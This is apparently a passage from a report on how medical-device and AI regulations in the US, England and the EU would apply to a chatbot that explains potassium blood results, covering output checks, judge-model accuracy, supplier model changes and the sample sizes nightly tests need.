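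| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Hazards and the evidence for each control | Before use and after changes | Clinicians at the maker and at the health organisation | No set figure |
| Britain's device regulations | The finished device and its maker's processes | Before and after sale | The maker, or an approved body for higher risks | No set figure |
| SR 26-2 | Data, design and results of numerical models | Before and during use | Independent experts inside or outside the bank | The bank sets limits, and generative AI is excluded |
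| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Data, outputs and management | Before and after sale, from 2027 or 2028 | Usually the provider; a notified body for medical devices | The provider declares accuracy by its own measure |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Data, model, outputs and management, all as suggestions | Before and during use | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Suggested, with no figures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | Before certification, then about once a year | A certification body | No |

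### One chatbot under several regimes

Suppose a company sells hospitals in America, England and Germany a chatbot that explains blood test results to patients. One patient's potassium is 6.8 millimoles per litre. The chatbot drafts, "Your potassium is above the usual range of 3.5 to 5.3. Bananas and potatoes contain a lot of potassium, so you may want to eat less of them." Each statement is accurate, but potassium at that level can stop the heart, and the patient needs to go to hospital at once.

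The company has two output checks. If a potassium result is 6.5 or higher, a fixed rule replaces the draft with an approved message that sends the patient to emergency care and alerts the clinic. A judge model checks all other drafts for missing warnings.

In the United States, the company must first determine whether the chatbot is a medical device. If it tells particular patients what to do about their results, it probably is. The FDA's discussion paper would place an answer about potassium high on the scale of harm. The paper's benchmarks for recognising emergencies would suit this case well, but they don't exist yet, so the company would have to agree individually with the FDA on what evidence to provide.

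In England, the manufacturer's safety officer records "critical result presented as minor" in the hazard log and lists the fixed rule as a control. The hospital's safety officer repeats the exercise locally and may find that the hospital's laboratory sends potassium results under a label the rule doesn't recognise. The rule would then never trigger for that hospital's patients, however well it performed in the company's tests. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the company must also satisfy Britain's device regulations.

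In Germany, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a notified body's assessment under EU device law. That requirement would also make the software high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. Until then, the Act mainly requires that patients know they are dealing with a machine. If a hospital group also wants an ISO 42001 certificate, another auditor will review the software company's risk assessments.

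The potassium hazard could therefore appear in the company's device risk file, its English hazard log, its AI Act documents and its ISO 42001 records, and again in each English hospital's log. The AI Act lets a manufacturer combine some of its paperwork with the device file, and the hospital's repetition is useful because the hospital can find the laboratory label. Most of the remaining duplication does not make patients safer. *Innovating global regulatory frameworks for generative AI in medical devices* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2026) calls for countries to collaborate on research into regulation, and an agreed set of test cases would be a good place to start.

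None of this work has required anyone to measure the judge model's accuracy. The company could do so by testing it on 300 drafts that each lack a vital warning and several thousand sound ones. This would take clinicians perhaps a few weeks, much less time than the paperwork, and every regime in the table could use the result.

Patients' understanding of the message is also largely untested. The FDA's list includes communication and trained actors, but scripted actors may describe symptoms more completely than real patients do. The hospital would still have to ask some patients what they did after reading their results.

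The company may find it easier to restrict the chatbot to general statements such as "potassium helps your muscles work" and argue that the product is education, not a device. A patient with a potassium of 6.8 would then get general information about muscles and no warning. If the argument succeeded, device law would not apply in any of the three countries, and in America almost no outside examination would remain. England's safety standards would still apply because they don't depend on device status.

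### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the developer replaces the underlying language model. The fixed rule for potassium still works because it doesn't depend on the model. The judge model may do worse, either because it runs on the same model or because the new drafts contain faults that nobody tested it on.

Under current FDA practice, when a medical device changes, the company has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and may need to apply again. For some changes, it can avoid reapplying by getting the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan in advance. Such a plan suits an update the company designs itself, and Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI are hard to specify beforehand. According to Arnold & Porter, the discussion paper mentions possible responses ranging from a note in the company's own quality records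 to FDA approval before the change.

DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to reassess the hazards when it modifies the product. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. An ISO 42001 certificate stays valid when its holder switches to a new model, and the auditor may not learn of the switch until the next yearly visit.

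A company can meet these duties only if it knows about the change. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect a change made by a model developer. The surest way is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. Without such a contract, the company can ask the chatbot the same questions every night and compare the scores, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024.

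Nightly tests need to be large. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of the test questions and the new model doubles this to 4%. If the company accepts a false alarm about one night in 20, a test of 100 questions would miss the change on about 63% of nights, and a test of 500 would miss it on about 15%. If a judge model marks the answers and the same developer has just updated it too, the chatbot and the judge may change together.

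A fixed version gives the company time for a better comparison of the old and new models. It can run both on last month's results, showing patients only the old model's answers, and have clinicians read the cases where the two disagree. But developers eventually switch off old models, so the company has to finish its tests by the developer's deadline. If a regulator must approve the change first, the approval may come too late.
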